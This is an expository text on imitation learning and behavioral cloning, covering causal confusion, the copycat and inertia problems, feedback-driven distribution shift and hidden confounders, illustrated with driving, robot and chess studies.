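The model gains .072 by being perfectly consistent and loses .046 by leaving out valid judgments that don't fit a weighted sum, for a net gain of .026. Goldberg reports .028, and the small difference comes from using rounded averages. A neural network might lose less because it can represent more complicated judgments, but it could also fit some of the random errors.

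Goldberg reports a Δ of −.017 for the average of all 29 psychologists. Averaging had already canceled most of the random error, so the model had little left to remove, and it still left out any judgments that don't fit a weighted sum.

Copying preserved the psychologists' faulty weighting of the scores. The model's correlation with the diagnoses is $G$ times $R_e$, or .31 for the typical psychologist, compared with .46 for the best weights. That gap of .15 is about five times the gain from copying. Averaging all 29 psychologists raised $G$ only from .68 to .72, so they must have shared much of the same faulty weighting. Adding three of the scores and subtracting two others gave a correlation of .44, higher than any psychologist achieved. Goldberg quotes a 1965 warning by Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that a model will keep any misconceptions its judges share.

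Other researchers have repeated the comparison in many fields. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, combined 35 studies with 1,110 such models and 52 tasks, including predicting stock prices and judging heart disease. The models did better than the people in 42 tasks, and the average gain in correlation was .07. The gain was .12 for novices and .03 for experts, but the range of uncertainty for experts included zero, and they found no clear evidence that the gain depends on expertise. They also estimated that the literature might be missing 12 tasks and that including them would raise the average gain to .10.

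### The clean-up effect and its cost

Engineers noticed something similar when they cloned machine operators. Some clones performed better than the people they copied, which Bratko calls the clean-up effect. In his review of the early experiments, he reports that this happened occasionally in every domain, including pole balancing, flying, operating cranes and machining metal with electric sparks, but he gives no figures for how often. He also warns that the methods did not reliably produce a successful clone, and that clones often failed when the task changed slightly.

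Some of the cleaning came from pruning, which removes parts of a decision tree that rest on too few or too inconsistent examples. This gets rid of random slips, but a rare exception can look just like a slip. In the commute, ten correct responses to fallen branches would look like ten times the driver braked for no reason the rule can explain.

Pruning can even remove something the task requires. Bratko's decision tree for pole balancing did not use the cart's position or speed, although the task was to bring the cart to the center of the track. Those variables influenced the student's pushes too irregularly, so the program had pruned them as noise.

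### Outperforming many demonstrators at once

Most large models copy many people, which allows a different way of filtering out their habits. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained networks built like language models to predict the next move in human games from an online chess site. Networks trained only on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, but a network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

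The two successful networks outperformed their demonstrators only at a low temperature, a setting that makes a model choose its most probable move more often. Zhang and colleagues prove that some such change is necessary if every expert is equally likely to have supplied the answer in any given situation. A perfect imitator of *k* experts reproduces the average of their choices, $\bar f$, and so earns the average of their rewards $R(f_i)$:

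$$R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

An imitator that averages its experts can't beat the best one, because an average can't exceed the largest value in it. Sampling at a low temperature turns the average into something close to a majority vote.

Suppose 40% of players find the best move in a certain position and the rest split evenly among six bad moves. A perfect imitator plays the best move 40% of the time, but at a very low temperature it plays it nearly always. Now suppose 55% of players make the same tempting capture, which loses the game, and 45% find the best move. The imitator plays the best move 45% of the time, but almost never at a very low temperature. A low temperature acts like a majority vote, so it removes mistakes that differ from player to player and strengthens a mistake that most players share.

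The chess results fit this account. Lowering the temperature raised the network's estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, with much larger gains in a few positions, as expected if it removed occasional blunders. Zhang and colleagues also found that stronger players' moves varied less, which may be why the network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. But they compared only three sets of players and could measure variety only in common positions. They add that removing errors this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

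In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on simulated experts who wrote about fictional facts. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, a language model trained on their writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly. Abreu and colleagues point out that real non-experts often share misconceptions, so their errors are rarely independent.

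They describe two other ways for a model to outperform its sources. It can combine facts that no single expert knew together, although this was harder. On questions that needed two such facts, a model scored 34%, compared with 20% for a simple guessing strategy. The model scored more than 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step. It can also draw on different experts for different topics. This worked very well even when each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, provided there were enough experts and they wrote mainly about what they knew.

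Drawing on different people is the more promising way to correct a tacit rule. If a thousand city commuters watch brake lights and only a few watch the gap to the car ahead, a clone would learn to watch brake lights. But if most recordings of forest roads come from locals who have learned to look for deer, the clone could learn forest driving from them and city driving from the commuters.

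## What is causal confusion, and what have the experiments shown?

Causal confusion occurs when a clone relies on something that correlates with the demonstrator's action but didn't cause it. In 1992, Sammut and colleagues described an early example, an autopilot cloned from recordings of pilots in a flight simulator. It set full thrust whenever its airspeed passed 127 knots. This rule reversed cause and effect, since the pilot had opened the throttle first and the aircraft had sped up as a result. The learning program only searched for readings that predicted the pilot's thrust setting, and an effect of the setting can predict it as well as a cause can. When the researchers pruned the program's decision tree more heavily, they got a sensible rule.

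Anyone who knows how aircraft fly can spot such a backwards rule by reading a small decision tree. Most clones are now neural networks, whose weights nobody can read this way, so researchers usually look for causal confusion in how a clone behaves.

### When more information makes a clone worse

De Haan and colleagues illustrate the problem with two imagined driving policies. Policy A's input images show the windshield and the dashboard, while policy B gets the same images with the dashboard masked out. A light on the dashboard comes on as soon as the driver brakes, so policy A learns to brake when the light is on. Both policies have a low training loss, but only policy B, which has less information, drives well.

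An invented example shows how closely a policy can match the driver just by following the brake light. Suppose the camera takes 10 frames a second, and the driver repeatedly brakes for five seconds and then drives for 20. The light in each frame shows what the driver was doing just before it. A policy that brakes whenever the light is on disagrees with the driver in only two of every 250 frames, the first frame of each stop and the first frame after it, so it is right 99.2% of the time. On the road it would never start braking, because the light comes on only after braking has begun.

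De Haan and colleagues explain the correlation with a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. The previous situation and the previous action have arrows to every part of the current observation, but only some of those parts have arrows to the driver's current action. For example, a pedestrian in the road made the driver brake a moment ago, which turned on the brake light. The pedestrian is still there, so the driver is still braking. The light and the braking are therefore correlated, although the light has no arrow to the braking.

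The difference shows up if someone sets the light deliberately, which causal notation writes as *do*:

$$p(\text{brake} \mid \text{light on}) = 0.98 \qquad\quad p(\text{brake} \mid do(\text{light on})) = 0.20$$

The first number describes the invented recordings, in which the driver is braking in 49 of every 50 frames that show the light on. The second is what an experimenter would find by switching the light on at random moments, because the driver would ignore it and brake in 20% of frames, as usual. De Haan and colleagues argue that a clone can withstand any distribution shift only if it relies solely on the true causes of the expert's actions, because a shift can break the link between those actions and anything else.

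The researchers tested the idea on five tasks. In MountainCar, a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot, and the other three tasks are the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. For each task, they trained two clones with identical networks on the same computer-generated demonstrations. The "confounded" clone also received the demonstrator's previous action, either as an extra number in its input or as a symbol drawn on the game screen, while the "original" clone did not.

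Both kinds of clone predicted held-out actions almost perfectly. With more demonstrations, the original clones approached the expert's reward. The confounded clones either needed many more demonstrations to do as well or never did. In Pong, the confounded clone had a lower held-out loss than the original clone but earned less reward, so an engineer choosing between them by held-out loss would have picked the worse player.

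### Searching for the right inputs

As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues propose training clones that look at different parts of the input and then finding out which one works. If the input has *n* parts, each part may or may not be a cause, which gives 2ⁿ possibilities. MountainCar with the previous action added has three parts, so eight possibilities, while Hopper has 14 parts and 16,384 possibilities.

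Instead of training thousands of separate clones, they trained one network that can behave like any of them:

$$\min_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_{G}\Big[\ell\big(f_\phi([X \odot G,\; G]),\, A\big)\Big]$$

Here $X$ is the observation, $A$ is the expert's action and $G$ is a mask, a list of *n* ones and zeros. Multiplying $X$ by $G$ blanks out the parts where the mask has a zero. The network $f_\phi$ also receives $G$, which shows which parts are missing. Training draws a new random mask each time, and the network learns to predict $A$ as well as it can from the remaining parts.

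Recordings can't show which mask is right, because a mask that includes a nuisance correlate may predict the recorded actions better than the true one. De Haan and colleagues therefore used one of two kinds of new information:

- **Expert queries.** Clones with random masks act for a while, and the program picks out the situations in which they disagree most. The expert says what to do in those situations, and the program favors masks whose clones agree with the expert.
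- **Episode returns.** A clone with one mask plays a whole episode and the program records its total reward. It then fits a weight to each part of the input, which is high if episodes with that part visible tended to go well, and uses the weights to choose the next mask.

The program keeps the search manageable by estimating *n* weights instead of scoring every mask. To do this, it has to assume that each part of the input contributes independently.

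Choosing by episode returns worked better overall. On MountainCar and Hopper, it reached nearly the reward of the original clones after tens of episodes, and de Haan and colleagues checked that it had kept the true causes and dropped the previous action. They compared it with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a learner until its behavior is hard to distinguish from the expert's. GAIL needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well on Hopper and never beat chance on the Atari games.

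The expert-query method earned more reward than DAgger with far fewer queries. DAgger needed hundreds of queries to reach a similar reward on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper. Expert queries did not help on the Atari games, which de Haan and colleagues think is because agreeing with the expert is an imperfect proxy for scoring well.

The choice between expert queries and a reward-based search would also affect whether the clone keeps a tacit rule. Expert queries would keep the brake-light rule, because the driver's answers would follow it. A reward-based search could drop the rule if the test drives include cars with broken lights and a clone that cannot see the lights has learned to watch the gap. The experiments did not test this, because the demonstrators did not use the nuisance correlate.

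The method also needs each part of the input to represent one thing. Images aren't divided that way, so for the Atari games de Haan and colleagues first trained another network to compress each frame into 30 or 50 numbers. This worked well in Pong, where changing the numbers the method had rejected altered the symbol on the screen but not the ball or paddles. However, the compression lowered the reward somewhat. When they deliberately mixed the three MountainCar inputs together, the score fell from −137 to −145 with episode returns and from −140 to −165 with expert queries (closer to zero is better).

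De Haan and colleagues say they validated the solution only in simplified settings. They planted the nuisance correlate themselves, so unlike engineers who work with real recordings, they knew it was there and could tell when the method had removed it.

### The copycat problem

In all five tasks the planted correlate was the previous action. Wen, Lin and colleagues argue in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) that the previous action also accounts for many natural cases of causal confusion. Successive actions are usually alike, and a clone that sees the last few frames can often work out what the demonstrator just did, so it can easily get a low loss by repeating that action. They call this the copycat problem. In their example of a car waiting at a red light, a policy that always repeats the last action predicts the driver's action correctly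 in every frame except the one in which the driver sets off, but on the road it would never set off.

De Haan and colleagues cite a realistic case from Wang and colleagues, who trained two driving policies in the game *Grand Theft Auto V*. Only one of the policies received its car's past positions as input.

| Measure | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
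| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The policy with history predicted the recordings better but drove worse on all three driving measures. The ranges for interventions and collisions overlap, so the evidence for those two is weaker than the averages suggest. The results are consistent with the policy copying its past actions, but they don't show that it was.

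Wen and colleagues tested for copying more directly. They used six simulated robots and gave the clones only joint positions, from two successive frames so that they could infer speeds. They then trained a small separate network to predict a robot's next action from only its previous nine actions. If a clone had learned to copy previous actions, its actions should be easier to predict this way than the demonstrator's. The clones' actions were easier to predict for all six robots. For the two-legged Walker2d, the prediction error was 0.0247 for the demonstrator and 0.0046 for the clone. In an example Wen and colleagues show, the Walker2d clone falls over because its right knee repeats the same movement instead of bending. Some clones of HalfCheetah, a running robot, never started to move.

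Their remedy trains two networks against each other. The policy converts its observations into a set of internal features, and an adversary learns to predict the previous action from those features. The policy is trained to make that prediction fail. But the previous and current actions are so alike that a policy that discarded everything about the previous one could no longer predict the current one. Wen and colleagues therefore give the adversary the current action as an input. Hiding what the two actions have in common then doesn't make the adversary less accurate, so training favors removing only what is specific to the previous action. They also penalize the total amount of information in the features.

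| Robot | One frame | Two frames | Two frames, de Haan and colleagues' method | Two frames, Wen and colleagues' method | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1300 | 1750 | – | 2150 | 2348 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 145 | 1086 | 1780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | – | 671 | 4963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −68 | −54 | −10 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 474 | 1296 | 2428 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 714 | 1250 | 1336 |

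The new method raised the average reward for every robot and more than doubled it for Walker2d. On Hopper, a version without the information penalty had over ten times the held-out prediction error of the ordinary two-frame clone (9.48 against 0.89, in thousandths) but earned more than twice its reward. Choosing between these two by held-out error would have picked the worse policy.

The table also shows that seeing a second frame helped five of the six robots even without any remedy. The clones did copy, but learning about speed usually helped them more than copying hurt them. De Haan and colleagues' method did worse than plain two-frame cloning on all four robots it could run on. Wen and colleagues attribute this to its need for cleanly separated inputs, which it could not obtain in these tasks.

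The researchers specified which correlate their method should remove, information an engineer may not have. Even with this advantage, the method did much worse on Walker2d than DAgger with 1,000 expert queries, which achieved a reward of 2170. The method also did not yet improve results significantly when the policy had to work from images.

### Cars that stop and don't restart

A driving clone can show similar behavior without seeing any history, if it knows its own speed. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained clones on recordings of simulated driving by a program that had full knowledge of the traffic. In the recordings, a car that has stopped, for example at a red light, nearly always stays stopped in the next frame. The clones learned to link low speed with not accelerating, so they stopped too often and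 had trouble setting off again. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem.

Masking the speed would not be a good solution, because whether the policy should brake depends on how fast the car is going, and a single image doesn't show that. The speed is partly a cause of the demonstrator's actions and partly a result of earlier ones.

Codevilla and colleagues counted a trip as an inertia failure if the car stood still for at least the last eight seconds before time ran out, without trying to accelerate. They trained clones on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, and the share of inertia failures rose with the amount of data. Most of the best overall results came from clones trained on only 10 hours. They attribute this to extra hours mostly adding more of the same common situations. The clones also reacted better to car models and colors that were more common in the recordings.

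The result also depends on chance. Two clones that differed only in their random training seed failed in different ways, one by hitting other cars and the other by stopping when nothing was wrong. Training the network to predict the car's speed from the image raised success in an unfamiliar town and weather from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic. Some cars still got stuck.

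A driving policy can avoid getting stuck through inertia by accelerating more, but it is then more likely to hit something. Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021) make this point in *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* and therefore measured both failures. Their program compressed the scene into 128 variables and kept only the two whose past values helped to predict the car's future speed. Compared with earlier methods, this cut inertia failures by more than 75% and collisions by more than 30%. The result supports the view that irrelevant inputs were doing harm. But they chose the variables by testing whether they helped to predict speed, and such a test identifies causes only if the data include every variable that influences the speed.

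### Robots that use too little of the past

Many robot policies built since these experiments are diffusion policies, which start from random noise and refine it step by step into a movement. They can represent several ways of doing a task, whereas a policy trained to minimize squared error tends to average them. Most also predict many future actions at once.

Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, measured copying in both types of policy on three simulated tasks. They trained a small network to predict each action from the one before it, and compared its errors:

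$$\text{predictability ratio} = \frac{\text{error on the demonstrator's actions}}{\text{error on the clone's actions}}$$

A ratio above 1 means the clone's actions are easier to predict than the demonstrator's, which is the sign of a copycat. The older type of policy scored above 1. Diffusion policies that saw a long history scored far below 1, and their actions depended 10 to 100 times less on the previous action than the demonstrator's did.

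For these policies, Torne and colleagues used almost the opposite of the adversary. They trained the policy to reproduce its past actions as well as predict future ones, so it had to keep information about the past actions. On four real tasks that require memory, such as moving exactly two scoops, these policies had an average success rate of 70%. Policies without history averaged 15%, and policies with history but without the extra training were close to zero on three of the four tasks. Past actions can show which of several methods the demonstrator has chosen, or how far along the task is. A policy that ignores them may start with one method and continue with another.

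So a clone can depend on its previous actions too much or too little, and the natural standard is how much the demonstrator depended on theirs. It is not clear that modern policies usually fail because they depend on past actions too little. *BPP* (Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Torne and colleagues' extra training helps only under some conditions, and still finds that robots rely on irrelevant details of the past.

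One of their tasks is to enter a seven-digit password on buttons that change places in every trial, so the robot has to remember how many digits it has entered. They tested how accurately they could read that number from the policy's internal features. For policies that predicted chunks of 10 actions, the readings were accurate on the expert's recordings, but the error was 7.2 times as high on the robot's own attempts, which look different. With chunks of 50 actions, the error was 2.9 times as high, and the robot succeeded more often. A likely reason is that repeating the last action is a poor way to predict the action 50 steps later.

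Sobol Mark and colleagues then tried what should have been an ideal fix, training the policy to report the number of buttons pressed so far. This made it more accurate on new expert recordings, but on its own attempts its accuracy fell from 86% to 18% and its success rate from 56% to 19%. The policy had apparently found a way to count that worked only when everything went as smoothly as in the demonstrations. They conclude that the main problem is coverage, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, and operators who rarely make mistakes record very few of them.

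*Gated Memory Policy* (2026) gives an example from a real robot that had to put a cup back where it came from. A diffusion policy with a long history never succeeded while the history included the robot's past joint readings, because those readings soon differed from anything in the training data. The researchers had to remove the joint readings and keep only the past images.

### Is it a causal problem at all?

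Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) argue in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* that these failures are ordinary distribution shift made worse by feedback, rather than causal confusion. A clone learns that braking usually follows braking. When it eventually brakes by mistake, that mistake becomes part of its next input, so it keeps braking.

Part of the argument concerns the word "confounder", a common cause that makes two other things correlate. In the experiments of de Haan and colleagues, the previous observation and action are common causes of the current observation and the current action. Spencer and colleagues point out that the data include all of these, so no confounder is hidden. Plain cloning would find the right policy given unlimited recordings that cover every situation and a network flexible enough to represent the expert's policy. They attribute failures to too little data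 or too limited a network.

The dashboard light example shows how this would work. In the first frame of every stop, the light is still off, a pedestrian is in the road and the driver starts to brake. A thousand stops contain a thousand such frames, only 0.4% of the recording, but a policy has to respond to the pedestrian to get them right. The recordings therefore contain evidence that the driver brakes for the pedestrian, and a clone that relies on the light has failed to use it.

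Feedback then determines how many errors a small error rate produces. Suppose a clone errs in a fraction ε of the situations in the recordings, and then acts for *T* steps. If errors had no effect on later steps, it would make about *Tε* errors. If each error can lead to unfamiliar situations in which the clone keeps making errors, the total can reach *T²ε*. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the totals are 0.1 and 10 errors.

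Spencer and colleagues distinguish three regimes. In the easy regime, the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly, and more data will bring its errors toward zero. In the hard regime, it can't, and the expert never visits some of the situations the learner will reach. This requires a method like DAgger, because only the expert can say what to do in those situations. In the Goldilocks regime, between these two, the learner can't copy the expert exactly, but the expert occasionally visits every situation. If the learner reaches no situation more than *C* times as often as the expert did, plain cloning makes at most about *CTε* errors, which is 0.5 in the example when *C* is 5. Spencer and colleagues show that a simulator and the existing recordings can reduce the errors further without asking the expert anything new.

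Spencer and colleagues also tested plain cloning on seven standard control tasks, with 25 demonstrations each. On nearly all of them, it came within the expert's margin of error. In Walker2d, for example, it scored 5349 compared with the expert's 5496. Wen and colleagues' clone scored only 592 on a robot of the same name, but its inputs left out speeds and forces. Spencer and colleagues say that when they repeated de Haan and colleagues' experiments with better optimization and different networks, the weak results there also became reasonable, though they give few details. They conclude that the usual benchmarks are too easy to show the failures that engineers see in real driving.

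Cloning can fail even with unlimited data if the expert acts on something the learner cannot observe, because the unobserved factor is then a real confounder.

The two accounts agree on most of the facts but differ more in what they recommend. Both predict low held-out loss and poor driving, with the failure appearing once the clone's own actions start to shape its inputs. If the problem is a wrong cause, an engineer should find that input and remove it, but if the problem is feedback, the engineer can keep the input and train on the situations the clone will actually reach. Spencer and colleagues note that smooth control often depends on knowing past actions, and the robots that Torne and colleagues trained to remember their actions support this. The inertia problem also fits the feedback account better than a simple division into causes and nuisance correlates, since a car's speed is both.

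They also differ over whether more data should help. Some of the confounded clones did catch up when trained on more demonstrations, as Spencer and colleagues would expect. Codevilla and colleagues found more inertia with more data, but this is not a clear counterexample because their recordings came from one small simulated town and did not cover every situation.

Park and Levine (2026) studied the effect of data in a more controlled way in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*. They wrote programs that could generate unlimited demonstrations by moving a simulated robot arm somewhat as people do, with smooth, varied movements and occasional mistakes. Clones that chose each action from the current state alone failed almost completely on two tasks, even with an endless supply of new demonstrations. Clones that committed to 25 actions at a time (half a second of movement) did far better.

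Too little data therefore cannot explain every failure. But this result does not refute Spencer and colleagues, who also allow for a learner that cannot represent the expert. The programs followed a plan chosen at the start of each movement, and the current state may not reveal that plan, so the clones may have been such learners. The result also does not show that the clones relied on a nuisance correlate. Park and Levine regard accumulating errors as one plausible explanation, but they cite work in which a policy that chose a new action at every step, based on an older observation, did as well as one that committed to chunks of actions.

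They also found that more data sometimes lowered performance slightly, even when the larger and smaller sets came from the same source. A network four times as large did not remove the effect. Some of the rise in failures that Codevilla and colleagues saw might therefore have nothing to do with biased recordings or causal confusion.

The dispute matters less for tacit rules of thumb, because even unlimited data would only bring the clone closer to the driver's own policy, which includes the brake-light rule.

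### A correction module that relearns the whole task

In one recent case, a mathematical proof shows why a clone goes wrong. Guo and colleagues wanted to improve a large robot policy, the base policy, after installation without retraining it. In their method, an operator watches the robot and takes over when it is about to fail. A small network, the correction module, learns from these takeovers how to adjust the base policy's actions. At each moment of a takeover, the module's training target is the operator's action minus the action the base policy proposed.

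It seems natural to tell the module what the base policy wants to do. Guo and colleagues prove that this defeats the purpose. Let $a_b$ be the base policy's action, $a_h$ the human operator's action, $x$ the images and other inputs, and $\Delta$ the module's correction. The module's error is

$$\Delta(a_b, x) - (a_h - a_b) \;=\; \big[a_b + \Delta(a_b, x)\big] - a_h$$

The left side is the error of a module that learns a correction, and the right side is the error of a policy (in square brackets) that learns the operator's whole action. These errors are equal for every training example. Each such policy also corresponds to exactly one correction, which is the policy's action minus $a_b$. The two learning problems therefore have the same solutions.

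Suppose the operator moves the gripper 7 millimeters to the right in some situation. If the base policy outputs 10 millimeters, the target correction is −3, and if it outputs 4, the target is +3. A module that receives the base action as input can output "7 minus the base action" and be right both times. It has then learned the operator's movement from scratch, and the base policy's contribution cancels out. The module, a small network trained on a few takeovers, then has to solve the whole task in situations where a much larger policy has already failed.

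Guo and colleagues call this causal confusion, because the operator reacts to the scene and not to what the base policy intended. They stress that it differs from the inertia and copycat problems, where the shortcut is an approximation that better data might correct. In this case the shortcut is an exact solution, and more data will not remove it. With enough takeovers, though, the module would become a good clone of the operator. The practical harm still comes from a small network and little data, much as Spencer and colleagues would predict.

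The fix was to stop giving the module the base action. It still receives the images, the robot's joint positions, the time, and the size of the base policy's intended movement. The proof does not guarantee that this will work, because the base policy computes its action from much the same images. A sufficiently powerful module could in principle reconstruct the action and cancel it as before. Removing the input makes this shortcut hard for a small network to learn, but experiments are needed to find out whether that is enough.

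The most direct test was a simulated task in which a robot places a soft thermal pad on a target.

| Setup | Success rate | Overlap with the target |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy alone | 57.5% | 39.3% |
| With a module that sees the base action | 40.0% | 50.9% |
| With a module that does not see it | 95.0% | 80.4% |

When the module received the base action as an input, the robot succeeded less often than it did with no module. In many failures, the gripper hovered over the target and made small movements back and forth until time ran out. The average overlap improved, so the module had learned something useful, but far less than it learned without that input.

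Guo and colleagues also tested the method on a real arm pushing three types of plug into a power strip. The base policy, trained on five hours of demonstrations, succeeded in 10.0% of trials. Adding the correction module, trained on two hours of takeovers, raised this to 53.3%. Retraining the base policy on the same two hours with a variant of DAgger gave 20.0%. Each figure comes from only 30 trials, but the differences are large. The real-arm tests did not include a module that receives the base action as input, so the evidence that this input makes the difference comes from the proof and the simulation.

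## What happens when the demonstrator sees something the learner cannot?

Drones that film highways record each car's position and speed, but not its brake lights. Suppose such a drone films the driver who brakes when the lights ahead come on. In the recordings, the driver sometimes brakes 30 meters behind another car and sometimes keeps the same speed, and nothing recorded explains the difference. A clone trained on these recordings might therefore learn a worse rule than the driver's. If the driver brakes in 40% of such situations, the clone might learn to brake at random 40% of the time. Or it might learn to brake only once the car ahead has visibly slowed, which happens shortly after its lights come on.

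The drone example comes from *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2020). In the paper's causal graph, the brake light has an arrow to the driver's action, because the driver responds to it, and another to the outcome, because whether an action turns out well depends partly on what the light signals. The light is therefore an unobserved confounder of the action and the outcome. The positions and speeds also have arrows to both, and the action has an arrow to the outcome.

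A simplified version shows how much this can reduce the clone's accuracy. The drone sees only the traffic, which is either 0 or 1. The driver also sees the light, which is either 0 or 1 independently of the traffic. The right action depends on whether the two match, so the driver is always right. But in the recordings, the driver takes each action half the time, whatever the traffic. A clone that copies these frequencies perfectly is right only half the time.

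### How a clone gets stuck on its own guess

Giving the clone a memory creates a new problem, even though it might help the clone work out the hidden cue from what has happened so far. Suppose a prize lies behind one of two doors and stays there for a whole game. The demonstrator knows which door it is and opens it every round. The clone sees only which doors the player has opened so far.

In the recordings, the demonstrator first opens the left door in half the games and the right door in the other half, then opens the same door in every later round. The clone learns both patterns correctly. When it plays, it picks a door at random and keeps opening it, so in half of all games it opens the wrong door every round.

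Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this a self-delusion and explain it with a similar example, in which one box holds a prize and the other a frog. When the demonstrator opens the left door, the prize must be there:

$$P(\text{prize left} \mid \text{demonstrator opens left}) = \frac{1 \times \frac{1}{2}}{1 \times \frac{1}{2} + 0 \times \frac{1}{2}} = 1$$

The 1 and the 0 are the probabilities that the demonstrator opens the left door when the prize is on the left and when it is on the right. The same calculation is wrong for the clone's own choice, because the clone chose without knowing where the prize was. It opens the left door with probability ½ in both cases, so the choice says nothing about the prize:

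$$P(\text{prize left} \mid do(\text{open left})) = \frac{\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{2}}{\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{2}} = \frac{1}{2}$$

The *do* marks the clone's action as an intervention, so the odds stay even until the clone sees what is behind the door. The probability then rises to 1 if the prize is there and falls to 0 if it is not, in which case the clone should open the other door from then on.

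Showing the clone the outcomes is not enough alone, because this demonstrator never opens the wrong door, so the recordings contain no example of what to do after finding nothing. Even if the demonstrator makes mistakes, a clone can draw the wrong lesson from a failure. Ortega and colleagues show this with five slot machines. One pays out 75% of the time and the other four pay out 25%. The demonstrator knows which machine is best and plays it 60% of the time, and plays each of the others 10%.

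Suppose a clone has learned these probabilities exactly. It plays machine 3 and wins nothing. If it treats its own choice as evidence, as it would the demonstrator's, the choice multiplies the odds that machine 3 is the best by six (0.6/0.1), while the loss divides them by only three (0.75/0.25). The probability that machine 3 is the best therefore rises from 20% to 33% despite the loss. If the clone treats its choice as an intervention, only the loss counts, and the probability falls to 8%.

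Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 rounds for each method. Without interventions, the learner settled on a wrong machine in two of the three runs, and in one of those it played machine 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds. With interventions, it was mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three runs.

More demonstrations do not help. Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, trained a neural network on an unlimited supply of demonstrations from the slot machine game, and its choices closely matched the deluded calculation. The network had learned to predict the demonstrator correctly, but the demonstrator knew which machine was best and the network did not, so those predictions were a poor guide to its own play. The copycat problem can produce similar behavior, but it can occur even when the clone sees everything the demonstrator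 used.

Vuorio and colleagues also give a driving example. People who have heard the weather forecast slow down for ice they cannot see. A clone without the forecast could take its own high speed as evidence that there is no ice. Vuorio and colleagues expect the worst delusions when the demonstrator acts consistently and the environment gives noisy feedback. If the observations soon reveal the hidden cue, as when the car starts to slide, the clone's own actions matter less as evidence. For this reason, Ortega and colleagues think the effect may be negligible in many practical settings.

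DAgger solves the problem if the demonstrator is available and knows the cue. In the door game, the demonstrator would label every round with the correct door, whichever door the clone had opened. The clone's choices would no longer predict the labels, so it would have to learn from the outcomes. Recordings alone cannot supply these labels. If the demonstrator opened the left door and the clone opens the right one, the recording does not show what would have happened next. Switching to a different recording does not work either, because the prize may have been behind the other door in that game.

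### When can a learner match the demonstrator?

Zhang and colleagues use a causal graph of the situation to test whether imitation can succeed. They erase the arrows that lead out of the action, so that it no longer affects anything, and look for a set of things the learner can observe that, once known, leaves no remaining connection between the action and the outcome. They prove that if such a set exists, the learner can match the demonstrator's average performance by copying how often the demonstrator took each action for each value of the set. They also prove that if there is no such set, no method can guarantee a match from the graph and recordings of what the learner can observe.

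The drone's view of the highway fails the test because the brake light still connects the action and the outcome after the arrow from the action to the outcome is erased, and the learner cannot observe that light.

The same graph passes if we remove the arrow from the light to the outcome. Suppose the light ahead is faulty and flickers at random, but the driver reacts to it anyway. The light then affects the outcome only through the driver's actions. A clone that brakes as often as the driver in each traffic situation will do equally well on average, but it will also brake needlessly as often as the driver does.

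The test also justifies ordinary cloning in the simplest case, where the learner observes everything the demonstrator uses. But it only determines whether the learner can do as well as the demonstrator, and someone must first draw the graph, which is hard if the demonstrator cannot name the cue.

Even if the graph fails the test, the learner may still be able to match the demonstrator when the recordings contain more information. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the demonstrator succeeds 82% of the time, and the recordings include both the outcome and an intermediate effect of the action. From these, the learner can calculate that always taking one particular action would also succeed 82% of the time.

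### Working around a hidden cue

Without the demonstrator's help, a learner needs some other source of information about the cue, or an assumption that replaces it.

**Inferring the cue.** Vuorio and colleagues let the learner act in the environment and train a network to infer the cue from how the environment responds. Because the learner acts without knowing the cue, its actions add no information about it, and the network has to rely on the responses. The researchers then use this network to estimate the cue in the demonstrator's recordings, and train a clone that takes the estimate as an input.

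In tests on three simulated control tasks, the method matched DAgger on two and came close on the third, without asking the demonstrator anything. In one task, the controls for a spacecraft's left and right engines were sometimes swapped, and only the demonstrator knew when. The method assumes that the cue stays the same for a whole episode, which is truer of an icy road than of a brake light. It also requires letting a half-trained learner explore, which may be unacceptable in real traffic.

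Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, separate what only the demonstrator sees from noise that nobody sees. In their example, airline staff set profit margins using knowledge of seasons and events that the data lack. Operating costs, which the staff do not know when they set the margin, then push the actual prices up or down. A learner should infer the season as well as it can but should not imitate the effect of the costs.

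Plain cloning can mistake an effect of the demonstrator's past prices for a reason to raise prices. If costs that the learner cannot see stay high for several weeks, the demonstrator may keep prices high, and last week's high price may reduce this week's sales. A clone might then learn to charge more when sales are low.

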